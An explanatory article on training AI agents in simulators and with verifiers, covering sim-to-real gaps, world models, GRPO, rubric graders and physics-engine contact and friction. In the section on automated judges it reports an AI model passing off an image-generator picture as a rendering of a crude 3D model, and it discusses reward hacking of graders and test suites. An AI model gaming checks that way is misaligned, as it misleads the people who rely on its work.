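# Training General AI in Simulators of the Physical and Social World

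## What it means to train an AI in a simulator

Training an AI system in a simulator means letting it practise in an artificial version of the setting where it will later work, much as pilots practise in flight simulators. Roboticists have long used this method, and researchers now also apply it to office software, customer service, laboratory science and simulated populations. AI has improved fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt in seconds. A good simulator might make practice similarly quick, and safe, in fields where a real attempt takes hours or breaks equipment. Some researchers see this as a route to general AI, meaning a system that can handle almost any task about as well as a person.

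### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to place a cup on a shelf. The *agent* is the system that controls the arm. It takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees the result of each. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the cup, the shelf and the table. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including things the robot's camera cannot detect, such as how heavy the cup is or how slippery its glaze is. The camera provides only an *observation*, which is a partial view of the state.

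The agent chooses each action using its *policy*, a rule that is usually a neural network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible next action. The history matters because a single picture can't show, for example, that the robot felt the cup slip a second ago.

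A *reward* is a score that tells the agent how well it did, for example 1 if the cup ends upright on the shelf and 0 if it does not. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, at first almost at random, and the training algorithm makes those that led to higher reward more likely. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first movement until the cup is standing on the shelf or broken. Training can take an enormous number of rollouts. With a real arm, someone has to clean up and reset the scene after each failure, whereas modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

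The catch is that the agent then has to work on a real shelf. If the finished policy succeeds in 90 of 100 simulated attempts and 60 of 100 real ones, the *sim-to-real gap* is 30 percentage points: simulated score minus real score. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and take its absolute value,

G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

where π is the policy and J its average total reward. Keeping the sign is more useful, since a positive gap means that the simulated score was too optimistic. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments themselves, in friction for instance, or in camera noise. A policy that tolerates such differences can transfer well from a rather crude simulator. Nor is a small gap worth much alone: a policy that drops every cup in simulation and every cup in reality has a gap of zero.

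The scoring rule can be wrong too. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot inserts a part, and the simulator counts a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Someone has to redefine success to fix this, because more accurate physics would not correct the rule.

### Three kinds of simulator

A *simulator* is any system that takes a state and an action and returns what would happen next. The oldest simulators are programs. To simulate physics, engineers write equations for motion and contact, and a computer solves them in small time steps. Engineers simplify the physics to keep this fast, for example by treating bodies as perfectly rigid. Shorter time steps generally give more accurate results but take more computing. A program can be exact when people invented the rules it simulates, as in chess.

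A simulator can also be a neural network trained on recordings. Engineers collect video or other sensor data, together with the actions that someone took at the time, and train the network to predict what happens next. They don't have to write equations for effects such as friction, but they can't be sure what the network will predict in situations unlike those in the recordings.

Language models can simulate environments that communicate in text. For example, when the agent types a command, the language model writes what a real computer would have returned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes two models built for this purpose from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains. A language model can also play a person, such as a traveller who wants to change a flight, and answer the agent's questions as that person might.

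Researchers often call the learned simulators *world models*, but the term has spread well beyond them. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that builds software for generating three-dimensional scenes, has proposed a way of sorting out the usage. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides the systems by what they put out:

- A renderer outputs pixels for human eyes. It can show a cup from any angle, or a city from a drone, without any explicit model of the geometry, so the city may fall apart when someone tries to drive through it.
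- A simulator outputs state, that is, geometry and physics on which other programs can compute. It can work out what happens when somebody pushes the cup.
- A planner outputs actions, such as the movements of a hand that picks the cup up.

World Labs treats simulation as the most consequential of the three, though it has a commercial interest in this view because it sells something close to a simulator. It is right that a picture can look realistic while the physics behind it is wrong. But the categories overlap. A video model that receives motor commands and returns the next camera images is a renderer by its output, yet a robot policy can train in it, and roboticists call it a world model. For training, it is therefore useful to define a world model broadly, as any simulator that a neural network has learned from data.

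### Yang's proposal

Sherry Yang, a computer scientist at New York University, set out the case for training agents in such models in February 2026. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, starts from the observation that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents where actions are cheap. She concludes that the main obstacle elsewhere is the expense of acting, and proposes to put a learned model between the agent and reality. She writes it as

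W = (T̂, R̂, Ĝ),

where the hats mean that each part is an estimate from data. T̂ stands for the dynamics: given recent camera images and motor commands, it predicts the next images. R̂ is the reward, a judgement of whether the cup ended up where it should, which in robotics often comes from a model that can read images. Ĝ is the distribution of tasks, meaning which jobs come up in real life and how often. Yang thinks earlier work neglected this last part. A robot that has practised only with empty mugs on bare shelves is badly prepared for a full wine glass and a crowded cupboard.

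The agent practises mostly inside W. Its developers occasionally run it in the real world to test it and collect new data. They use the data to improve the agent and correct the world model, so the next round of practice takes place in a better simulator.

Besides saving money, training in a simulator avoids slow feedback, which can destabilize the learning algorithm. If the result of an action arrives hours later, the policy has changed in the meantime, and the algorithm has to reweight the action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. That ratio can grow exponentially with the number of updates in between. If each of 100 updates made some rare action 5 per cent more likely, the ratio would reach 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and one stale rollout could outweigh the rest. Common algorithms clip such ratios to prevent this, but then the agent may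 learn almost nothing from the expensive rollout. Simulators are also safer, because an agent that learns to use a computer by trial and error on somebody's live bank account can do irreversible damage.

Yang names the Dyna architecture of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, as a precursor to the scheme. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described an agent that alternates between acting in the world and in a learned model of it, and showed results on a navigation task. In the simplest version, the agent takes a real step, learns from the outcome, and records in its model what that action led to in that state. It then takes several imaginary steps in the model and learns from them as if they had happened. The 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already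 allowed for world models that would often be wrong.

Work on Dyna mostly dealt with one task at a time. Yang wants one world model to serve many tasks, arguing that they all take place in the same world, under the same physical laws. This argument is more convincing for physical objects than for people, whose behavior follows no comparable laws. Hers is a position paper, and its own experiment is modest. She trained video models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the training loss kept falling as model size increased, which means that larger models fit recorded video better. This does not show that a robot would learn more from them. Yang's gold standard is the agent's performance in the real world without further training there.

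### World models and general AI

The hope that world models lead to general AI draws on an old idea about minds. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and try out actions there first. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese-language account of the pursuit of general AI, reports a modern version from the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, in which intelligence builds a model of the world and simulates outcomes in it to avoid serious mistakes in reality. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in 2022 that any system able to reason, plan and act in the real world would need to be built on a world model.

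A 2024 experiment that 蒋 recounts illustrates what may be missing without one. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly as soon as it had to make a detour. An agent with an accurate map could have worked out a new route. In principle, an accurate model of an environment is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal there.

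Richens, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues turned this intuition around. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must already have such a model inside it. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state completely. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and on each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the policy can then recover the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

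√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 if the agent handles goals of 11 steps, and at most about 0.07 if it handles goals of 101 steps.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. For example, the robot might choose between making the cup stand on more than k of n tries and making it stand on k or fewer. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows how often the cup stands. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

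However, an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and even a far-sighted agent's model may lack rare transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that competence at every goal is generally unattainable, and that good behaviour on some goals guarantees only that the agent has some parts of a model.

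The theorem concerns what a capable policy contains, however the agent acquired it, so it doesn't favor training in simulators. An equally capable agent trained in the real world would satisfy its conditions just as well. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses its model to plan. If anything, it is a reason for caution about simulators, because it applies to them too. An agent that has mastered a simulated kitchen contains an accurate model of that simulation, including its errors. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, the agent will have to do some of its learning through real interaction, at the speed of the real world.

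Some critics also question the goal itself. 蒋 reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards "world model" as a label for everything current AI lacks, and that she says it is unclear whether an internal representation of physical reality would bring general intelligence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that mathematics and logic follow explicit rules and need no experience of the physical world, so reasoning as such cannot require a world model.

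### Rival routes

One alternative is to gather more real experience. Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are competent enough to be useful, they will collect experience in the world and improve from it. He thought this "flywheel" could start very soon, and sooner for narrowly defined jobs. Yang objects that scaling up real interaction costs too much and is unsafe where mistakes are serious. That seems right for a chemistry laboratory. The objection is weaker for Levine's robots, because customers would be paying for the work that generates the data, although somebody must first make the robots competent enough to do that work.

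The other alternative is to have models reason through an unfamiliar task without practising it. Yang objects that reasoning not grounded in a world model lacks empirical verification. Later evidence gives this alternative some support. The roboticist Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without training on those tasks. He attributes this to its earlier training on first-person video of people and recordings of remotely operated robots, so the ability still depended heavily on real data. Vedder still expects robots to need reinforcement learning to become reliable, and he bets on conventional, hand-written simulators for it. Yang distrusts those simulators because their physics and images differ from reality.

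A more basic objection to both of them is that accurate simulation itself takes a lot of real-world data, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues. Yang concedes this for science and engineering, where she calls the lack of experimental data a fundamental challenge and asks laboratories to start logging what they do. Her scheme saves real-world effort only if each real rollout that goes into the world model makes possible many useful simulated ones.

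## Why tests are fast in mathematics and programming and slow elsewhere

Mathematicians and programmers can find out almost at once whether an attempt worked, and simulators are meant to make this possible in other fields. Mathematicians can use a *proof checker*, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Lean is a widely used proof checker. Programmers have *test suites*, which run software on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. Both are *verifiers*, procedures that decide whether a result is correct.

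### What a fast test offers

When an AI system submits a proof of a small lemma to Lean, Lean usually checks it within seconds, using little computing time. The result is exact and doesn't depend on who runs the check. A wrong proof does no harm, and the system can try again from exactly the same starting point. Its developers can also run thousands of attempts in parallel.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that an AI can practise in an environment if it can be reset, allows many attempts, and has a way to score each attempt automatically. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, names five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes a few seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. A single proof fails the last condition because it is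 either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score.

This exactness has limits. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Test suites are weaker because they cover a finite number of inputs. A function that correctly sorts 20 test lists might fail on an empty one, or might just contain 20 memorised answers.

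Many tests are fast only because somebody did the slow work beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming exercise. Without them, a judge would have to redo the mathematics or read the code line by line. A simulator takes much more work to prepare, but engineers build it once and can then test every later attempt quickly. Unlike a correct answer key, though, a simulator's result is an estimate of what would have happened.

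### How a verifier trains a model

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a language model writes several answers to the same problem, the verifier marks each one, and the training algorithm makes the successful answers more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers with one another. In its simplest form, answer i gets the *advantage*

A_i = r_i − r̄,

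where r_i is its reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and r̄ is the average reward of the group. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the network so that the word choices in the correct answers become slightly more probable and those in the wrong ones slightly less. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a lot of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

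Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, so it can find methods that no person has written down. But training this way takes a huge number of tests. Ten thousand problems, with eight answers each and ten passes through the set, require 800,000 tests. At two seconds a test, a thousand machines finish in under half an hour. If each test took a day, the same machines would need more than two years.

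Wei concludes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He argues that fast, accurate verification lets the network learn more in a given time, because it gets many updates, each with a strong signal. He also thinks this explains why AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

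Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But researchers pick benchmarks because they are easy to verify, and Wei himself observes that a benchmark without this property would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains many easily verified tasks that AI has mastered and very few hard-to-verify tasks to compare them with. The argument from how training works is stronger than this one.

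Wei's favorite success is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. People wanted only that answer, and it could be scored directly, so it didn't matter whether the system learned anything general. By contrast, a robot's practice with simulated cups is useful only if the skill carries over to real ones.

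A fast score can also measure the wrong thing. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks on which AI may surpass top experts includes mathematics, code and "amount of time spent watching videos". A company can measure viewing time to the second, and a system trained on it will presumably get very good at keeping people watching, whether or not that is good for them.

### The Fermat proof

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Checking proofs of this theorem by hand had been slow. In the first year after a prize was announced in 1908, people produced 621 wrong proofs. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap,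 and Wiles spent a year trying to close it.

Dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the Lean version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The agents followed a known, simplified version of Wiles's argument, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to do next. They put existing mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic contrasts this with the AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

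Even with Lean, the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that breaks a theorem into a graph of smaller statements and keeps each in its own file. Lean can check each file separately, so an agent could find out whether its own lemma was right without waiting for the others.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's guidance. However, Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, to contain any mistakes. Separate machines were also needed because, when agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100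 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

The attempts were also expensive to produce, even though a verifier makes bad ones cheap to reject. The first proof took about 6 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes, and the second took about 2 billion. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newer model, lists a price of $40 per million tokens. At that price, the second proof would cost about $80,000, not counting what the agents read.

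### Robots, businesses, drugs and laws

Testing a robot arm by having it place cups on a real shelf lacks most of the properties of a fast test, though the score is nearly exact because anyone can see whether the cup is standing. The arm moves at its own speed, and somebody has to put the cup back after each attempt, never in quite the same spot. If an attempt and the reset together take a minute, a robot working day and night makes 1,440 attempts a day and needs almost two years to make a million. A hundred robots would need about a week, but the developers would have to buy them, repair them and clean up after them.

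A business is harder to reset. If an agent running a shop raises prices in March, it can't go back to the first of March and try lower prices on the same customers, who have already seen the increase. Profit is easy to measure, but its causes are hard to identify, because a good month may be due to the weather or a competitor's closure. Some parts of a business do allow fast tests. An online shop can show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare sales within days. But the decisions that determine whether the firm survives, such as whether to open a second shop, are rare and never recur in the same circumstances.

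In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign hundreds of patients to take the drug and others to take a placebo. Comparing the groups makes up for being unable to treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But finding out whether a drug helps people survive for five years still takes at least five years, however many patients take part. Doctors can measure something earlier, such as blood pressure, but that measure may improve without the patients living any longer. A failed attempt can also injure people.

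A policy change can lack all six properties. Suppose a government raises the school leaving age. The effect on earnings appears over decades, while the economy also changes. The government can try the policy in only one country, or in a few regions if it runs a pilot, and repealing the law does not undo its effects on the pupils. The policy fails even the first of Wei's conditions, because people disagree about what would count as success. For example, better statistics would not settle whether an extra year of school is worth it to a pupil who hates being there.

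Published figures for the time and cost of one test are rough, and Yang gives only orders of magnitude. The figures for freelance projects in the table below come from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real commissions of the kind people post on online job platforms. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes later runs from July 2026.

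| What has to happen | Time and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks an easily verified answer | A few seconds | Wei |
| An agent trains a machine-learning model | Hours to days | Yang |
| An agent attempts a freelance project | Up to 24 hours; budget of $50 or $150, before human review | Center for AI Safety |
| A professional completes a freelance project | 11.5 hours and $200 (medians) | Mazeika and colleagues |
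| Scientists validate a discovery | Months | Yang |
| Mathematicians check a difficult new proof by hand | Months to years | Anthropic |
| Researchers establish whether a diet benefits a population | Years | Wei |

Mathematics is a slow field in this table when people check the proofs, but it became fast once somebody wrote the proofs in a form that Lean could read. Nobody can put a question about diet into such a form, because the answer depends on what happens in human bodies over several years.

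### When results arrive late

Slow tests also damage the learning itself, because the policy changes while a result is on its way and the algorithm has to reweight the result by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. If each of k updates changes the probability of action a by a factor of 1 + ε, this ratio is

π_k(a) / π_0(a) = (1 + ε)^k,

where π_0 is the policy that chose the action and π_k the policy k updates later. A change of 2 per cent per update looks harmless, but 1.02¹⁰⁰ is about 7.2, so after 100 updates one old result counts as much as seven fresh ones. If the action became 2 per cent less likely each time, the ratio would fall to 0.13 and the result would hardly count at all. For a whole series of actions the ratios multiply. Ten actions that have each drifted by a factor of 7.2 have a combined ratio of roughly 400 million.

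This arithmetic assumes that every update pushes in the same direction. If the probability went up or down by 2 per cent at random, most of the changes would cancel, and after 100 updates the ratio would typically lie between about 0.8 and 1.2. Actual training falls between the two cases. But learning steadily raises the probability of actions that seem to earn reward and lowers the probability of those that don't, so the probabilities of the actions that matter most tend to drift furthest.

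Clipping, the usual remedy, takes effect early. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, an action that becomes 2 per cent more likely at each update reaches the limit after ten updates. If a successful result arrives after that, the algorithm makes no further change. Yang adds that expensive actions tend to be rare and have large effects on the outcome, so the correction is least stable for the most consequential decisions.

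The drift depends on the number of updates, not elapsed time, so developers could keep the ratio at 1 by pausing training until each result comes in. But if every test takes a day, the agent then gets at most 365 rounds of learning a year, however many tests run in parallel. With Lean, it can complete that many rounds in an afternoon.

Yang considers two ways to learn without waiting. An agent can imitate recordings of experts, but these are expensive to collect, and agents trained on them often fail in unfamiliar situations. It can also learn from a fixed store of past attempts, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The agent then has to be pessimistic about any action the records don't cover, and in practice the training is unstable and sensitive to small choices in the set-up. The world model she prefers could also predict how long each action would take and what it would cost,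 so the agent could try quick experiments before committing to slow ones. All this removes the delay, but if the feedback is wrong, the agent only learns the wrong behavior sooner.

### Commissioned work and written rubrics

AI agents have made a great deal of progress on work that takes a person to judge, which is evidence that AI can learn more than what a computer can check. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and finished work supplied by a professional. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, and another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published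 a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

Some of the rise comes from better equipment. By July the agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the money ran out. The human scores are also open to question. Scale Labs, which runs the reviews, reports that reviewers agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but when only 2.5 per cent of projects pass, two reviewers who passed that share at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Still, scoring errors could hardly produce a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent.

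The rise counts against a strict reading of Wei's rule. It is compatible with Karpathy's version, since he expects progress on unverifiable tasks to be slower and to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from verifiable tasks. For example, a model that has learned to write working code can use it to draw a floor plan or animate a logo. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, projects that involve dealing with people, and work that "requires waiting to evaluate", such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions would have ruled out the cup, the shop, the drug and the school law. Agents have become much better at work that a reviewer can judge in one sitting, even when its quality is hard to put into rules, but there is no comparable evidence for the harder case of work that nobody can judge until the following year.

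Results also vary within the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that take a professional longer. The agents finished some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday office tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

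Developers who want to train on such work need a substitute for the human reviewer. One candidate is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, each worth some points. A language model reads the agent's work, decides which criteria it meets, and adds up the points as the reward. For the tree-care advertisement, the rubric might require a length of about 60 seconds, the client's own voice-over, a scene showing a consultation, and the correct company name. The model can mark thousands of attempts in parallel, so the test is again quick, cheap and easy to copy.

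Grading with rubrics is still inexact. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for individual projects and dropped them, because work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A video can have the right length and voice-over and still be painful to watch. Anthropic's more recent results for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, suggest the same problem. The benchmark reports both rubric scores and *Elo* ratings, which are based on side-by-side comparisons of two models' work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric scores, 61.2 and 61.8 per cent, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four. Fable 5.2 leads clearly by rubric, with 66.1 per cent, but is slightly behind Opus 5.5 by Elo.

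A language model asked for an overall judgement without a rubric can pass work that human reviewers reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models. It then passed 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3 per cent for human reviewers, and 18.8 per cent of the work of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3 per cent. One project required GPT-5.5 to deliver a three-dimensional model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The three-dimensional model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the three-dimensional file and inspect the geometry, but operating professional software is one of the things that current AI does worst.

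The automated judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GRPO also relies only on comparisons, but it compares several attempts by one model at the same project, while the correlation is based on different models' averages over many projects. If one attempt contains a genuine but plain picture and another an attractive fake, a judge that looks only at pictures will reward the fake. Training will then make fakes more common, and the judge's error will grow.

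Some work in mathematics and programming is also slow to evaluate. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving or that anyone will understand why it holds, and Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation written for people. Testing a machine learning idea may take days of computing, and it may be years before others find out whether the idea led anywhere. A test suite shows that a program works today, but the quality of its design becomes clear a year later, when somebody else has to change it. An agent trained only to pass the tests is not penalized for writing code that nobody else can maintain.

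## Physics engines and AI systems that build robot simulations

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move and push against each other. The usefulness of a robot's practice in simulation depends on the engine's physics and on the numbers engineers put into it.

### One step of a physics engine

The engine moves the simulated world forward in short time steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. Suppose the arm has just let go of a 300-gram cup. The cup is 0.15 millimetres above the shelf and falling at 0.1 metres per second, and the time step h is 0.002 seconds.

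The engine first adds up the forces that don't depend on contact, such as gravity and the pull of the arm's motors. Gravity alone would increase the cup's speed to about 0.12 metres per second. The engine then checks which objects are about to touch. To save time, it compares simple boxes drawn around the objects and examines the exact shapes only where the boxes overlap. At its new speed, the cup would fall 0.24 millimetres and end up slightly inside the shelf, so the engine registers a contact.

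Next it has to find a force that keeps the two apart. In the simplest formulation, each contact must satisfy

d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, f · d = 0,

where d is the gap between the surfaces at the end of the step and f is the force pushing them apart. In other words, surfaces can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. Here it takes about 6.7 newtons to slow the cup so that it just reaches the shelf. In the following step it takes 14 newtons to stop the cup, and after that 2.9 newtons, the cup's weight, to hold it up. Friction acts sideways and can't exceed μf, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the resting cup stays put until something pushes it sideways with more than about 1.5 newtons.

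Once the engine has all the forces, it updates the velocity v and then the position x, which is called integration:

v′ = v + hF/m, x′ = x + hv′,

where F is the total force and m the mass. If the policy uses a camera, a renderer then computes the picture from the shapes, materials and lights. It doesn't have to do this at every step, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs a new one only about every 17 steps.

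Someone has to give the physics engine the mass of each object and how it is distributed, the friction between each pair of materials, the stiffness of anything that bends, and the strength and delay of each motor. Small errors in these values matter: if an arm moves at half a metre per second and its motors respond 40 milliseconds later than the engine assumes, the hand travels two centimetres past the intended point before it reacts.

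### Contact, cloth, liquids and wear

Contact is hard to simulate because forces change abruptly. When a real ceramic cup lands on a wooden shelf, the impact lasts much less than one time step, so the engine gets the peak force wrong even if the cup ends up in the right place. When several objects touch, each contact force affects the others, so the engine has to solve for all of them together and usually stops at an approximate answer. For perfectly rigid objects, there may be more than one answer. For example, the weight of a four-legged table can be divided among its legs in infinitely many ways, and the engine has to pick one. Some engines let objects overlap slightly and push them apart as stiff springs would, but stiffer springs require shorter time steps.

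Cloth takes more computation to simulate than a rigid object. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, whereas a towel modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000 for the positions alone. Once the towel folds, any part of it can also touch any other part. Liquids split, merge and cling to surfaces, so the engine has to track thousands of particles or divide the space into small cells. The rubber on a gripper's fingers wears smoother over thousands of grasps, but engineers normally keep its friction fixed throughout a simulation.

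### Measuring friction or varying it

Suppose the gripper holds the cup between two fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction on both sides has to carry the cup's weight, so

2μF ≥ mg, or F ≥ 2.94 / (2μ) newtons.

If the engineers set μ to 0.5 in the simulator, a force of 2.9 newtons is enough to hold the cup, and the policy might learn to press with 3.5. But if the real glaze is slippery and μ is only 0.3, holding the cup takes 4.9 newtons, so the policy will drop every real cup despite succeeding every time in the simulator.

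One remedy is to measure. The engineers can cover a board with the gripper's rubber, put the cup on it and tilt the board until the cup slides. At that angle, μ equals the tangent of the angle, so a cup that starts to slide at 17 degrees has a coefficient of about 0.3. For quantities that nobody can measure so directly, engineers record a real movement and search for the parameters φ that make the simulated movement match it best:

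φ* = argmin_φ Σ_t ‖x_t^real − x_t^sim(φ)‖².

This takes time on a real robot and a simulation for every set of parameters they try, and they may have to repeat it for a new cup or a worn gripper.

Some videos also lack the information needed to build an accurate simulation. A cup sliding across a level table slows at a rate of μg (the coefficient of friction times gravitational acceleration) whatever its mass, so a video of it reveals the friction but not the mass. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes how the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group gave a general AI model a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, from which the model built a simulation in a physics engine. Other agents used the simulation to improve the robot's program. In one real trial, the robot pushed the bar over because the bar's mass could not be reliably inferred from the video.

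The other remedy, *domain randomization*, is to train the policy under many different settings. The engineers might draw μ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each rollout. A policy that can't detect the cup slipping then has to press with 7.4 newtons to hold it when μ is 0.2. If the cup is made of thin plastic that buckles above 6 newtons, no fixed grip works for every μ in the range, and the best one, 6 newtons, fails in about 7 per cent of rollouts. A policy with a touch sensor can do better by starting gently and tightening its grip when the cup slips.

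Randomization takes little time on the real robot, but it needs more computing and often makes the policy more cautious. Ten possible values for each of five parameters give 100,000 combinations. The range also has to include the real value, and varying a parameter does not help with an effect that the engine leaves out. Randomization and measurement work well together. If measurement narrows μ to between 0.25 and 0.35, a grip of 5.9 newtons holds the plastic cup across that range without crushing it.

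Engineers can vary appearance as well as physics. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe object detectors that did better when trained on artificial images with random lighting, textures and poses than when trained on real images alone. They also warn that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions.

### A video game and a walking robot

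An experiment with the video game Breakout shows how badly transfer can fail without such variation. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a low-cost test platform for AI that controls networked devices, such as the equipment in a smart building. In the simulated version of the game, the agent receives the image directly and the game pauses until the agent moves. In the real version, a camera films the screen of a second computer, the agent sends its moves through an emulated keyboard, and the game keeps running while the agent decides. Each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames.

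Zhou and colleagues scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. After 10 million training steps, the agent trained in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 in the real version. An agent trained in the real version scored 0.49, but its training took 19 days instead of about seven hours. The simulation-trained agent lost 99.8 per cent of its score when moved to the real version, a drop that Zhou and colleagues describe as a degradation of 1,160 per cent relative to human performance.

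The camera was enough to cause the failure. When the agent trained in simulation had to use the camera, it scored 0.006 even though the game still waited for its moves. The simulated rules were correct, since both versions run the same game. The blur, dimmer picture and slight distortion would hardly bother a person, but the agent had only practised with perfect images. The agents trained with the camera were nearly as fragile, and their scores also fell to about 0.02 when Zhou and colleagues shifted the picture by five pixels. The experiment is therefore better evidence about narrow training than about simulators in general, and it covers only one game and one learning algorithm. It also doesn't show how much of the gap randomized images would have closed.

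Walking is the best-known case of successful transfer from simulation to real robots. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robotics company Figure describes simulating thousands of its humanoids at once, each with different physical parameters, and exposing them to varied terrain, changes in the motors, trips, slips and shoves. One policy had to control them all. Figure says that it collected years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the policy then worked on real robots without further tuning, helped by rapid measurement of the forces in the joints.

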